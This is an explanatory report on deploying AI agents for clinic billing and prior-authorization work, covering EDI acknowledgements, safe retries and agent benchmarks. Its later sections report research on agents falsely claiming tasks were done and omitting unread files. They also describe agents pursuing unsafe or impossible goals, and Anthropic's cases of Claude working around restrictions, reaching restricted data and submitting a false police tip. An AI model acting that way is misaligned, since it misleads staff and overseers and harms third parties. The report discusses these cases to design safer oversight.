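Patient-matching software tends to miss a patient's record more often than it picks the wrong patient's. *Evaluation of real-world referential and probabilistic patient matching* tested two methods on 30,000 manually reviewed records from a US health information exchange. A traditional method, which weighs similarities between two records, found 63.7% of the true matches. A method that also draws on a reference database of people's details found 93.5%. About one in 2,000 matches was wrong with either method. The records were typed, so software would probably miss more matches with faxes, where names and numbers can be misread.

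*Leveraging Machine Learning and Robotic Process Automation* (Stevens, Hartman and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a complete process at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. The test used 690 scanned colonoscopy reports from outside clinics, many of which send their reports by fax. A model searched each report for the date of the patient's next examination, and an RPA script entered the date in the record. If the model's confidence was 70% or lower, the report went to a queue for staff. The model was specially trained and dated from 2023; it was not a current AI agent.

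The process handled 80.7% of the reports correctly. It missed 130 of the 395 follow-up dates (32.9%) but made only three wrong updates to patients' records. Making the model more sensitive led it to extract wrong dates, so the hospital chose to tolerate missed dates instead. Staff could still find a missed date in the queue, but nobody would routinely check a wrong date already in the record.

The three wrong updates occurred because the script relied on an older report or overrode a clinician's change, not because it misread characters. The team added checks for both problems. A clinic's agent could make a similar mistake if it read an insurer's faxed refusal correctly but filed it after a newer approval.

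The cautious threshold left a lot of work for staff. Between October 2023 and the end of 2024, the system processed 16,563 reports and updated 4,512 records. Another 10,722 reports fell below the threshold. If they resembled those in the test, about 70% of them contained no follow-up date.

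## EDI transactions and their acknowledgements

After the scan, the clinic bills the insurer by EDI. The clinic gets more feedback this way than it usually would from a portal or fax line, because separate coded replies cover the envelope, the format, each claim and the payment. The main danger is that an agent mistakes an early reply for the final one.

### Inside a claim

A claim for the knee MRI might look like this:

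```
ISA*00*          *00*          *ZZ*CLINIC01       *ZZ*INSURER01      *261204*0930*^*00501*000000417*0*P*:~
GS*HC*CLINIC01*INSURER01*20261204*0930*417*X*005010X222A1~
ST*837*0001*005010X222A1~
BHT*0019*00*BATCH417*20261204*0930*CH~
NM1*85*2*RIVERSIDE CLINIC*****XX*1234567893~
NM1*IL*1*GARCIA*MARIA****MI*W12345678~
CLM*MRI-0042*900***11:B:1*Y*A*Y*Y~
REF*G1*PA55821~
HI*ABK:M25561~
LX*1~
SV1*HC:73721*900*UN*1***1~
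DTP*472*D8*20261201~
SE*11*0001~
GE*1*417~
IEA*1*000000417~
```

A real claim has more lines, for addresses and other details, but the same structure. Each line is a *segment*, which starts with a code for its type and ends with a tilde. Asterisks separate the *elements* of a segment, and colons divide an element into smaller parts. Senders can use other separators, and LBMX, an EDI vendor, says that most translation programs detect them automatically.

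The CLM segment contains the clinic's own claim number and the $900 charge. REF contains the insurer's approval number, HI contains the diagnosis (pain in the right knee), and SV1 contains the billing code for the scan.

An element's meaning depends on its position in the segment. In the clinic's NM1 segment, the five asterisks after "RIVERSIDE CLINIC" leave four elements empty and put "XX" in the eighth position, where it labels the next element as a National Provider Identifier. With one fewer asterisk, "XX" would be in the seventh position, which is for name suffixes such as "Jr".

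The first three and last three segments form three nested envelopes:

| Envelope | Opens and closes with | Contains | Count in the closing segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interchange | ISA, IEA | Everything in one transmission | Groups (1) |
| Functional group | GS, GE | Messages of one type | Messages (1) |
| Transaction set | ST, SE | One message, often with many claims | Segments (11) |

The segment count includes the ST and SE segments themselves. Each envelope also has a *control number*, which must be the same in its opening and closing segments. According to Justransform, another vendor, mismatched control numbers usually mean a bad file or a partial transmission. If the connection fails halfway through, the insurer's computer can detect that the end is missing.

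### Why a strict format still varies

The code 005010X222A1 in the example identifies the version of the rules for this type of claim. Texas Children's Health Plan's *TCHP 837P Medicaid Companion Guide* (2026) still uses this version. The clinic could also have sent its approval request by EDI, as a 278. X12, the standards body, notes in *Prior Authorization Automation Requires More Than Just a New Interface* that 005010 is the mandatory version for these requests too, but recommends the newer 008060.

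Code lists change more often than versions. CAQH CORE's *CORE Claim Acknowledgment (277CA) Data Content Rule* (2024) explains that X12 revises the status codes used in replies several times a year, when it may add, redefine or retire codes. An agent with an old list could send a correct claim and misunderstand the reply.

The largest differences come from the insurers. X12 sells licences for an implementation guide that applies to all of them, and each insurer can publish a *companion guide* with its own requirements. Federal rules forbid insurers to change an element's meaning but leave them many choices. The companion guides for two public insurance programmes show how far requirements can differ. CMS's *Standard Companion Guide Transaction Information* (2018) covers Medicare, which mainly insures people over 65. Gainwell Technologies' *DC Medicaid 837 FFS Claims* (2025) covers Medicaid,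 the programme for people with low incomes, in Washington, DC.

| Question | Medicare (CMS) | DC Medicaid (Gainwell Technologies) |
|---|---|---|
| Can a new claim replace an earlier one? | No, Medicare rejects it | Yes, if it gives the earlier claim's number |
| Does the claim need the provider's specialty code? | No | Yes |
| How can supporting documents arrive? | By mail, fax or electronically | The guide lists only electronic delivery |

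An insurer can also accept information and then ignore it. A billing code can have up to four modifiers, which are two-character additions that give details such as whether a procedure was on the right knee. According to the 2018 Medicare guide, the payment system considers only the first two modifiers, or in some cases only the first. If a clinic puts the important modifier third, the system will ignore it without returning an error message.

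Interface drift affects EDI too, even though there is no screen. When DC Medicaid moved to a new computer system, it replaced 100000 and 77033, the codes senders had used to address it, with DCMEDICAID. A November 2025 revision of its guide then changed the rules for identifying the provider. Someone at the clinic has to read these guides as well as the bulletins about the portal.

### Four replies to one batch

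Suppose the clinic sends 100 claims in one file, including the one for the MRI. It can receive four kinds of reply:

| Reply | What it covers | What a positive reply leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| TA1 | The outer envelope | Whether the contents are well formed |
| 999 | Syntax and the implementation guide's rules | Whether the insurer will process each claim |
| 277CA | Whether each claim can enter processing | Whether the insurer will pay |
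| 835 | Payment or refusal | Whether the clinic agrees with the decision |

The clinic gets a TA1 only if it requests one or if the envelope has an error. The 0 near the end of the ISA segment means the clinic hasn't requested one, so not receiving a TA1 is normal. The Minnesota Administrative Uniformity Committee, a group of insurers, care providers and state agencies, recommends this setting in its *Claim and Remittance Acknowledgments Best Practice*. Common reasons for rejecting an envelope include an unknown receiver and a control number the sender has already used.

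The 999 acknowledgement can report that a required segment is missing, but not that the patient has no insurance. The Minnesota committee warns that an accepted 999 doesn't mean the insurer has accepted anything for processing. DC Medicaid, for example, checks files at seven levels, and the 999 covers only the first two. Later levels test whether codes exist and whether the insurer recognizes the patient and provider.

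A 999 can also have the status "accepted with errors". CMS explains that this prevents a few faulty claims from delaying a whole batch, but Medicare rejects nearly all of those claims at the next stage. An agent that only checks whether the file was "rejected" would miss these faulty claims.

The 277CA is the first reply about individual claims. It might report that a claim was rejected because the provider number is missing, the date is invalid or the clinic billed the wrong insurer. For accepted claims, it usually includes the number the insurer has assigned. *Top Provider Questions*, from the Medicare claims processor CGS, confirms that CGS's 277CAs include this number. If the 999 rejects the file, CGS doesn't send a 277CA.

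The 835 is the electronic payment notice, which shows what the insurer paid and why it reduced or refused a payment. In its 2025 report, CAQH found that medical plans sent 87% of payment notices fully electronically, so this last reply sometimes arrives another way. CGS keeps electronic notices in the clinic's mailbox for only 14 days, so an agent that checks once a month could miss some.

Replies may also never arrive. Health Data Management's *CMS Claims File Processing* advises care providers to learn how long each step should take so they can recognise a late reply and act on it.

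### How seven claims disappear

The clinic's 100 claims might produce these results:

| Reply | Result | What the clinic knows |
|---|---|---|
| 999 | File accepted | The format is correct |
| 277CA | 93 claims accepted, 7 rejected | Seven claims need correction |
| 835 | 88 claims paid, 5 refused | Five refusals need review |

An agent that checks only the 999 will record 100 successful submissions. But the seven rejected claims never entered the insurer's payment process, so they won't appear in any 835. If each was for $900, the clinic is missing $6,300. The clinic may find out only when someone reviews old unpaid bills, and by then the insurer's deadline for claims may have passed.

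An insurer can accept a file of claims without accepting every claim in it. This is routine enough that X12's sample 277CA shows it happening with a file of five claims. Even if an insurer rejects only 1% of claims, independently of each other, about 63% of batches of 100 will contain at least one rejection.

Insurers report rejections in different places, so an agent that searches the replies for them may miss some. DC Medicaid sends content errors in a separate message, the 824. Its guide describes the 277CA in one place as covering both accepted and rejected claims, and in another as a reply to claims without errors. CAQH CORE notes that federal law doesn't require the 277CA, so its use varies. Some insurers report only that they accepted or rejected a claim, while others explain why.

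It is safer for the agent to look for acceptances, leaving every claim open until the insurer sends a reply accepting it, preferably with the insurer's claim number. The seven claims then stay on the clinic's list no matter where, or whether, the insurer reports the rejections. Software can match replies to claims because the 277CA includes the clinic's own number, MRI-0042.

Stedi's *Acknowledgments and ERAs overview* explains that a clinic can get several 277CAs for one claim. Stedi, a clearinghouse, sends the first after its own checks, and those from the insurer arrive later. An agent that doesn't check the sender could mistake the clearinghouse's acceptance for the insurer's.

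The clinic may not see the original replies, because CGS sends them to whoever submitted the file, often a clearinghouse. In one of the Minnesota committee's scenarios, the clinic sends claims in the clearinghouse's own format and gets replies in that format too. The clinic then depends on the clearinghouse to pass on all seven rejections.

### The same trap in purchasing

An agent that orders supplies can mistake confirmation that its message arrived for acceptance of its order. Suppose it sends an 850, a purchase order, for 500 boxes of gloves. The seller's computer replies with a 997, which confirms that the message arrived and has a valid structure. Change Healthcare's *HIPAA Simplified* points out that a 997 does not evaluate content, so the seller could send one even if it no longer sells the gloves.

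The seller accepts, rejects or changes the order in an 855. For example, the seller might offer 300 boxes now and the rest in three weeks. An agent that closes the task after the 997 would leave the clinic expecting all 500 boxes at once. In trucking, a 997 likewise confirms that a 204, the offer of a load, has arrived, but the carrier accepts or declines the load in a 990.

### Errors that an AI model adds

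There appear to be no published experiments that measure how accurately language models write or interpret X12 messages. Their error rates are therefore unknown, but the format and the insurers' checks indicate where different mistakes would surface:

| Mistake | Example | Where it would probably surface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong count | "12" in the SE segment when there are 11 segments | 999 |
| Nonexistent code | A diagnosis code with an extra digit | 277CA or 824 |
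| Invented provider number | Ten random digits | 277CA or 824 |
| Invented approval number | A made-up number in the right format | 835, as a refusal |
| Valid but wrong code | 73722, a scan with contrast dye, instead of 73721 | 835, or never |

The automatic checks catch formatting errors early but often don't catch factual errors until later. This suits language models poorly, because they can write plausible text without knowing the facts. In Awan and Raza's tests, some letters contained billing codes that nobody had given the models. An invented code in an EDI message could pass every check if it matched a real code.

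The 73722 error could lead to a denial if the insurer compares the claim with its approval for 73721. If it doesn't, the insurer may pay for a procedure that never took place, and the clinic would have to return the money. CMS's Medicare manual makes providers responsible for all claims that they, their employees or their agents submit. "Agents" here means people and companies, but a clinic could hardly expect to avoid responsibility because a program wrote the claim. The manual also requires providers to be able to link every electronic entry to a source document, which they can't do for an invented number.

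The effect of a mistake also depends on where it is in the file. Under the 2018 Medicare guide, certain errors before the first patient's details cause the whole file to fail, and checking stops there. A wrong digit in one patient's insurance number might cause one claim to be rejected, but a mistake in the clinic's own details at the top could cause all 100 to be rejected. When the clinic corrects that mistake and resubmits the file, it may discover others that the first check didn't reach.

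### Raw EDI or a structured record

A clinic could let the model write the whole X12 file. The difficulty is the amount of text that has to be exactly right. With 20 segments per claim, a batch of 100 claims has about 2,000 segments. If the model wrote each one correctly 99.9% of the time and errors were independent, the chance of a file without errors would be

$$0.999^{2000} \approx 13.5\%.$$

At 99.99% accuracy, the chance would be about 82%. Ordinary software can count segments and place asterisks without this risk.

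The alternative is for the agent to fill in a structured record, a list of named fields such as "billing code" and "date of scan". The process could work like this:

1. The agent identifies the patient and the visit.
2. Software copies the insurance number and birth date from the patient's record, the approval number that the agent saved there, and the clinic's provider number from a fixed setting.
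3. The model proposes the diagnosis and billing codes, and cites the sentence in the doctor's notes that supports each one.
4. Software checks that the codes were valid on the date of the scan, that the provider number passes its check-digit test and that the billing code matches the approval.
5. A translation program adds the separators, envelopes, control numbers and counts.

The model never has to produce the insurance number, so it can't invent one. Comparing the billing code with the approval would also catch the 73722 error, which an ordinary check for valid codes would miss.

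The clearinghouse Stedi accepts claims through an API, tests them against rules modeled on the insurers' own, and returns any errors as structured data. The clinic can then correct a claim before the insurer sees it.

Even with structured records, the model may guess the value of a compulsory field, so the record needs a way to mark a value as unknown and send the claim to a member of staff. The translation program can also contain mistakes. If it puts the approval number in the wrong segment, it will do so in every claim, whereas a model's errors would be more scattered. But such a consistent fault is easy to notice and stays fixed once someone corrects the program.

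A successful test proves more about a translation program than about an AI model. Before sending real claims to DC Medicaid, a new sender must submit at least three test files with at least 15 transactions each, all without failures. A translation program that handles 45 varied claims will handle similar ones the same way next month. But a model that errs independently on 1% of claims would process 45 without a mistake about 64% of the time, and senders can submit as many test files as they need.

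Having a model write raw EDI might still make sense for a rare message type for which the clinic has no translation program, if a validator and a person check the result. A model may be more useful for reading replies, because rejection codes are cryptic and insurers don't apply them uniformly. CGS's *277CA Edit Tool* gives the example of a claim rejected with the code A7:500. A7 means the claim contains invalid information, and 500 refers to a postal code, here the patient's. A model could explain this to staff and look up the right postal code in the patient's record. It shouldn't try another valid postal code, because the claim could then pass with a false address.

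### When the clearinghouse fails

All these replies depend on a working connection. In February 2024, the ransomware attack on Change Healthcare disrupted clearinghouse and payment systems across the United States. According to CAQH, the data breach affected about 193 million people, the most in any US healthcare breach.

Insurers and care providers redirected messages to other clearinghouses, and some relied more on portals and manual work. After the electronic connections returned, insurers often handled payment backlogs in stages, or through advance or combined payments.

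The outage had no visible effect on CAQH's annual share of fully electronic claims, but a clinic that can't bill for several weeks may struggle to pay its staff.

During such an outage, an agent may see no error. It submits its file as usual, but no 999 arrives. A single missing reply may mean a problem with that file, but if every file since Tuesday morning has gone unanswered, the connection has probably failed, and the agent should stop sending and alert someone.

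Moving the work to portals brings back the problems of pages, logins and pop-ups, at a much higher volume than usual. If entering one claim takes five minutes, 100 claims take more than eight hours. Claims already waiting at the clearinghouse may still go out when it recovers, duplicating those entered through portals, so the clinic needs a record of how it sent each claim.

The clinic may not be able to switch to another clearinghouse on the day of the outage. The Medicare manual requires the provider to authorise a clearinghouse in writing, and the clearinghouse needs its own login from each Medicare contractor. A clinic could set up a second clearinghouse in advance, but CMS notes that some contractors may be unable to handle more than one for the same provider.

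## Confirming a submission, retrying it and knowing when to stop

The clinic's agent clicks "Submit" on the MRI request, and the portal returns a blank page. The click may never have reached the insurer's server, or the server may have filed the request and the connection dropped before the confirmation arrived. The agent can't tell which happened from the blank page. If it submits again, the insurer may have two requests for one scan, but if it doesn't, there may be no request, and the clinic may not find out until the patient asks about the appointment.

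### Duplicates and losses in numbers

Suppose 2% of successful submissions lose their confirmation on the way back. An agent that always retries after a blank page will create about 200 duplicates in 10,000 successful submissions. Never retrying avoids these duplicates but abandons every request that really failed.

If another 1% of submissions fail before the insurer files them, 10,000 submissions produce 100 real failures and 198 filed requests without a confirmation. The agent sees 298 blank pages, and about two-thirds of them belong to requests that the insurer already has. The results then depend on the agent's rule:

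| Rule after a blank page | Duplicates | Lost requests |
|---|---|---|
| Never resubmit | 0 | 100 |
| Resubmit once | About 200 | 1 |
| Search first, resubmit once if nothing is found | About 10 | 1 |

The last row assumes that a search finds 95% of the filed requests and never mistakes another request for the missing one.

With these rates, resubmitting without a search makes sense only if a lost request is more than about twice as harmful as a duplicate. That may be true of an approval request, since a duplicate mostly wastes staff time, but it may not be true of a purchase order, because the clinic could receive 1,000 boxes of gloves instead of 500. The rates also change from day to day. When a portal is overloaded, many more of the blank pages may be real failures.

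### Making a retry safe

The first precaution is a log that the harness writes before the click:

1. The harness records the order number from the patient's record, the name of the portal, the time and the status "sending".
2. The agent clicks "Submit".
3. If a confirmation number appears, the harness saves it and changes the status to "filed".
4. If anything else happens, the status stays at "sending".
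5. Before starting new work, the agent looks up every request that still has this status.

The harness should write the log entry before it clicks submit. If it wrote the entry afterward, a crash right after the click would leave no record of the submission in the log, and the next run would send the request again. The log should also allow only one agent to work on a request at a time. Otherwise two agents could both find nothing on the portal and both submit.

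Some receivers support an idempotency key, a unique code that the sender attaches to a request and the receiver stores with its answer. If a second request arrives with the same key, the receiver returns the first answer and files nothing new. The agent can then retry safely, but only if its harness reuses the original key instead of generating a new one for each attempt.

The key should come from the doctor's order. If the clinic built it from the patient's name and the type of scan, the receiver would treat a later scan of the other knee as a duplicate. Keys are mainly used with APIs, and a portal form seldom has a place for one. It may have a field for the clinic's own reference number, which won't block a duplicate but makes the request easier to find. In EDI, resending a file with its original control number may let the insurer recognise the repeat.

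Without a key, the agent has to search the portal's list of requests before it resubmits. It looks for one with the right patient and billing code, filed after the log entry. The filing time matters because the patient may have had a similar request last year. If the agent finds the request, it copies its number into the record.

An empty result is harder to interpret because the list may take a while to update. The agent can check this by looking for another request that the clinic filed recently and has a confirmation number for. If that one is missing too, the list is out of date, and the agent should wait. If the list is current and the request still isn't there, the agent can resubmit once. After a second blank page, staff should call the insurer.

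Other actions need their own limits:

| Action | Rule for repeating it |
|---|---|
| Loading a status page | Repeat a few times, with a longer wait each time |
| Uploading the doctor's notes | Check the list of attachments first |
| Submitting or withdrawing a request | Search first, then repeat once at most |
| Logging in after a timeout | Repeat once or twice |
| Logging in after the portal rejects the password | Don't repeat |

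Logins need the strictest retry limit because many sites lock an account after several wrong passwords. If the agent shares an account with the clinic's staff, the lock stops their work too. The limit has to apply to the account, not to each request. With 100 requests waiting and three login attempts allowed for each, an agent could enter an expired password 300 times.

### When the agent reports success wrongly

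These rules only work if the agent recognises that a result is uncertain. Agents often report a task as done when it isn't, which researchers call false success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) measured it on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps, by comparing what agents claimed with the contents of the apps' databases. Among agents that explicitly signal when they have finished, false successes made up 75.8% of failures. Some agents claimed completion after only reading data. False success was more common on easier tasks, where agents claimed completion after very little exploration.

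The 75.8% is a share of failures, so a reliable agent would still report few false successes, but staff would miss most of the failures it did have. If the clinic's agent failed on 5% of 10,000 requests and the same share applied, it would report 379 of the 500 failures as successes, and staff would learn of only 121.

Asking a second AI model to read the first one's record is a weak check. In the same study, models acting as judges treated longer, more complex sequences of actions as evidence of success. A judge could find an agent that struggled with a form for 40 steps more convincing than one that filed it in ten.

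Tests of agents that work with files and code show how such reports go wrong. Tosato (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents to review sets of files and checked which ones they opened. The tests covered eight proprietary models, each in its maker's own command-line tool, and four open models. Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, or about 55% of all runs, the final report was misleading because it either claimed a full review or left out the gap. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read everything. A clinic that asks an agent to check all 12 pages of a packet before faxing it could have the same problem.

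*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) sorted inaccurate claims by type and found that 235 of them, or 69.3%, overstated how well the task had gone. In 56 claims, the agent inferred a final result from an intermediate one. For example, one agent said that a program should start normally, although its test had never used the services the program depends on. An agent on the insurer's portal might make the same mistake if it uploaded the notes, saw "Upload complete" and reported that it had submitted the request.

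Users see such errors outside laboratories too. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported problems, counted 679 reports of agents misstating what they had done, or 10.3% of the total. People who post about a problem aren't a random sample of users, so these figures are weak evidence of how often agents make such errors.

Better models make fewer mistakes, but they don't necessarily report the ones they make. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) tested current models on 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98% using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes. Most of the lost points came from misreading the page, and the models usually reported the work as done anyway. Sites outside the office suite may be harder. *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered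 real-world browsing tasks* (Hale, TechRadar, September 2026) describes research in which agents still struggled to browse on their own, despite claims that they could.

None of these tests used an insurer's portal, so they can't tell the clinic how often its own agent would wrongly report success. The clinic can reduce the effect of these errors by having the harness, rather than the model, decide when a request counts as filed. The harness could mark a request as filed only after it has saved a confirmation number and a later search of the portal has found the same number. Until then, the status would stay "unknown", whatever the agent reports. Neither a fax confirmation nor an early EDI reply shows that the insurer has accepted the request, so the same caution applies to them.

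### Pursuing a goal that makes no sense

An agent can also report its actions accurately and still cause harm by carrying out a task it should never have carried out. Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Just Do It!?*, call this blind goal-directedness, a tendency to pursue a goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. They wrote 90 tasks for a simulated desktop, 30 for each of three patterns of this behavior, and used them to test agents running on nine models. The agents saw screenshots and an accessibility tree and could take up to 15 steps.

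One of the nine models, o4-mini, also served as the judge and answered two questions about each run: did the agent set out to do the undesirable thing, and did it finish doing it? On a sample of 48 runs, the judge agreed with human reviewers 93.75% of the time. These are the averages for all nine models:

| Pattern | Example from the tests | Similar case at the clinic | Set out to do it | Finished it |
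|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring context | Sharing meeting notes that contain private remarks | Faxing a whole patient file when the insurer needs two pages | 81.1% | 52.5% |
| Guessing when the task is unclear | Running one of two scripts without reading either | Choosing one of two patients with the same name | 74.0% | 42.6% |
| Contradictory or impossible goals | Creating a 20,000 GB partition on a 54 GB disk | Requesting advance approval for a scan that has already taken place | 87.4% | 28.9% |
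| All tasks | | | 80.8% | 41.3% |

The completion rate is lowest for the third pattern because nearly half of those tasks were impossible. Attempting them could still do damage. When the disk program refused to create the huge partition, some agents turned to sensitive system commands, which sometimes left the computer unable to start.

The share of tasks on which agents set out to do the wrong thing ranged from 63.3% for Claude Opus 4 to 95.5% for DeepSeek-R1. The two smallest models looked safer because they finished only about a fifth of the undesirable actions, but the researchers attribute this to a lack of skill, so these agents could become more dangerous if they became more skilled.

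Instructions helped, but not enough. When Shayegani and colleagues told the agents to consider safety, privacy and feasibility, the average rate fell from 80.8% to 65.2%. Also telling them to pause and reflect before each step lowered it to 61.4%. Claude Opus 4 improved most, from 63.3% to 21.1%, while the small model Qwen2.5-7B became slightly worse. Some agents recognised the problem and went ahead anyway. In one run, o4-mini wrote that a command would make confidential files readable by everyone, recommended a safer command, and then typed the unsafe one. An agent may therefore not stop after writing a warning in its reasoning, but the harness could block the next action when such a warning appears.

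The rates are far higher than a clinic should expect in ordinary work. The researchers refined the tasks in pilot runs until the tasks reliably produced the behaviour, and newer models have replaced all nine. Still, a portal can easily create a similar situation. In one of the tests, agents filling in a tax form assumed that the user was a citizen and had a disability, because that lowered the tax. Suppose an insurer's form asks whether the patient has completed six weeks of physiotherapy and continues only after a "Yes", but the record shows four weeks. An agent told to "Get this scan approved" can't succeed honestly. If the instruction is instead "Submit the request if the record supports every answer, and otherwise report what is missing", the agent can complete the task by stopping and reporting that the record is two weeks short.

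### Anthropic's report on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases in which this kind of behaviour reached real organisations. It groups them into four categories: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, reaching data behind an access restriction or a fee, and getting around limits in a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified the agencies and judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

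Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses "persistence" to mean that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. In one case, a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submission. A clinic could face the same risk if it has an agent prepare requests for a doctor to review. Having the harness disable "Submit" until the doctor approves would be safer than relying on an instruction to wait.

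In the best-known case, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and used its form to send a tip, claiming to recall seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description of the perpetrator. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October, and they called the delay unacceptable. They found the tip marked as spam and said that nobody had forwarded it to investigators.

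Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that the model's instructions banned logins, new accounts, personal data, purchases and destructive submissions, but "did not rule out form submissions." A list of permitted actions is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because the agent stops if it reaches an action the list's author overlooked. The clinic's harness could allow its agent to submit one type of form on three named portals and nothing else.

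Clearer limits won't solve the whole problem. According to a summary on the developer forum PyTorchKR, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), Anthropic thinks some failures might not have happened if the test tasks had specified their targets, permitted actions and network boundaries. Anthropic adds that people give models ambiguous tasks every day, so it also relies on training and automatic classifiers. The report describes individual cases and doesn't show how often an agent behaves this way in ordinary use.

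### Reasons to stop and hand over

The clinic can decide in advance which situations end the agent's part of the work:

| Situation | Why the agent can't settle it | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer requires physiotherapy notes, and the record has none | Any substitute would be a guess or an invention | Asks the physiotherapy practice for the notes |
| The order is for the left knee, and the doctor's notes describe the right | Both entries look valid | Asks the doctor |
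| The portal shows a new legal declaration above "Submit" | The clinic hasn't agreed to the new wording | Reads it and decides who may sign |
| The portal asks for proof that the visitor is a person | The insurer put the check there to keep programs out | Completes the login, or asks the insurer what automated access it allows |
| A submission is still uncertain after a search and one retry | The portal has no more evidence to offer | Calls the insurer |

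Contradictions are easy to overlook because an agent may read only one of the two sources. Software can compare some items, such as the side of the body given in the order and in the notes, and block the form if they differ.

An agent should stop if the wording of a declaration has changed, even slightly. For example, "I confirm that this information is correct" might become "I confirm that the ordering doctor has reviewed this information". The agent can still click the box, but only someone at the clinic can know whether the doctor has done so. The harness can detect the change by comparing the declaration with a saved copy, as it can with required fields.

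An access check is a reason to stop even when the agent might be able to pass it. The insurer uses the check to control who enters the portal, and a clinic that lets a program get past it could lose its account. If the portal shows the check on every visit, the clinic needs either a person to do that part of the work or an arrangement with the insurer.

The handover should save the member of staff from repeating the agent's work. A useful note identifies the order, lists what the agent has already sent and any confirmation numbers, and includes the screen where it stopped and one specific question. "The order is for the left knee, but the notes of 12 November describe the right. Which is correct?" takes seconds to answer, while "Task failed" may require someone to go through the whole request. The agent should also save the form as a draft if the portal allows it, and record that it did so,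 because the member of staff may otherwise start a second request.

### The cost of stopping too often

An agent that hands every request to staff makes no mistakes, but it also saves no work. Suppose the clinic has 1,000 requests a month, and 50 of them need a person. A cautious rule catches 45 of these but also stops 10% of the other 950. Staff receive 140 handovers, 95 of them unnecessary, and spend nearly 12 hours on them at five minutes each. If the clinic cut the false alarm rate to 2% without missing more real problems, staff would receive 64 handovers, which would take a little over five hours.

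False alarms can also delay requests, since one that stops on Friday evening may wait until Monday. If two out of three questions are pointless, staff may get used to clicking "Continue" without reading, which removes the protection for the requests that need it.

Whether a stop is worthwhile depends on what the next action could damage. If $p$ is the chance that continuing leads to an error, $H$ is the cost of the error and $c$ is the cost of a handover, stopping pays when

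$$pH > c.$$

If a wrong submission takes three hours to sort out and a handover takes five minutes, the agent should stop and hand over when the chance of an error exceeds about 3%. If an error would take only a minute to fix, such as opening the wrong menu, the agent should try again, because a handover would take longer. This calculation is less useful for a false legal declaration or a disclosure of another patient's record, where staff time is only a small part of the harm. A fixed rule is better than an estimate in these cases, especially as the agent may misjudge its own chance of error.

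Published tests offer little help in finding the right balance. All 90 tasks in Shayegani and colleagues' tests invited an undesirable action, so an agent that refused everything would have had a perfect score. The results don't show how many legitimate tasks the cautious prompts would have stopped. The clinic would have to measure that itself by giving the agent both ordinary and faulty requests, then counting how many ordinary ones it refuses and how many faulty ones it carries out.

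The clinic can also make each stop less disruptive. The agent can set one request aside and continue with the next, unless the problem affects the whole portal. It can collect its questions for staff to answer twice a day, but send questions about urgent scans immediately. If staff keep giving the same answer to the same question, the clinic can add that answer to the agent's instructions, except for legal declarations, which someone has to reread each time the wording changes.

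## Errors across long workflows and repeated runs

The clinic's agent takes dozens of actions to complete a single MRI request, working in the patient's record, the insurer's portal and the fax software. Even if it rarely makes a mistake on any one action, it can still fail most requests, because one mistake is often enough to make a request fail. It can also complete a request on one run and fail an identical request on the next.

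### Completing a whole task

HealthAdminBench, a set of simulated websites built by Bedi and colleagues, is the closest published test to the clinic's work. Of its 135 tasks, 60 concern prior authorization, 60 concern claims an insurer has refused, and 15 concern orders for medical equipment such as feeding pumps. In one of the harder tasks, the agent submits an authorization request on an insurer's portal and then enters the authorization in the patient's record.

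Each task has a list of checks, such as whether the agent entered the right member number or attached the right notes. There are 1,698 checks across all tasks. A program inspects the websites for 1,177 of them, and GPT-5.4 judges the other 521, which mostly concern free text. The agent completes a task only if it passes every check. Some checks cover steps along the way, such as opening the list of diagnoses, so an agent can fail even if it reaches the correct result.

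In April 2026, Bedi and colleagues reported results for five models. All five worked from screenshots in the same standard harness, and two of them also ran with their makers' own computer-use tools. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed:

| Agent | Prior authorization | Refused claims | Equipment orders | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's tools | 38.3 | 25.0 | 73.3 | 36.3 |
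| GPT-5.4, OpenAI's tools | 26.7 | 18.3 | 60.0 | 26.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 15.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, standard harness | 16.7 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 14.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 16.7 | 5.0 | 33.3 | 13.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.3 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 11.9 |
| GPT-5.4, standard harness | 6.7 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 5.9 |

The choice of harness made more difference than the choice of model. GPT-5.4 completed more than four times as many tasks with OpenAI's tools as with the standard harness. The two best agents did well on equipment orders, which follow a fairly standard routine. But there were only 15 of these tasks, so each one changes the score by almost 7 percentage points.

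### How small error rates add up

With OpenAI's tools, GPT-5.4 passed 82.8% of the checks, more than any other agent in the table. A task has 12.6 checks on average. If the agent's errors were independent and every task had the average number of checks, its chance of completing a task would be

$$0.828^{12.6} \approx 9\%.$$

It actually completed 36 of the 135 tasks, or about 27%.

One reason for the difference is that errors cluster. If the agent never downloads the physiotherapy notes, it may fail three checks (downloading them, attaching them and mentioning them in its summary) but only one task.

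Tasks also differ in length, and short ones raise the average completion rate. Suppose half the tasks had 5 checks and half had 20. At 82.8% per check, the agent would complete 39% of the short tasks and 2% of the long ones, or about 21% overall, even though the average number of checks would hardly change.

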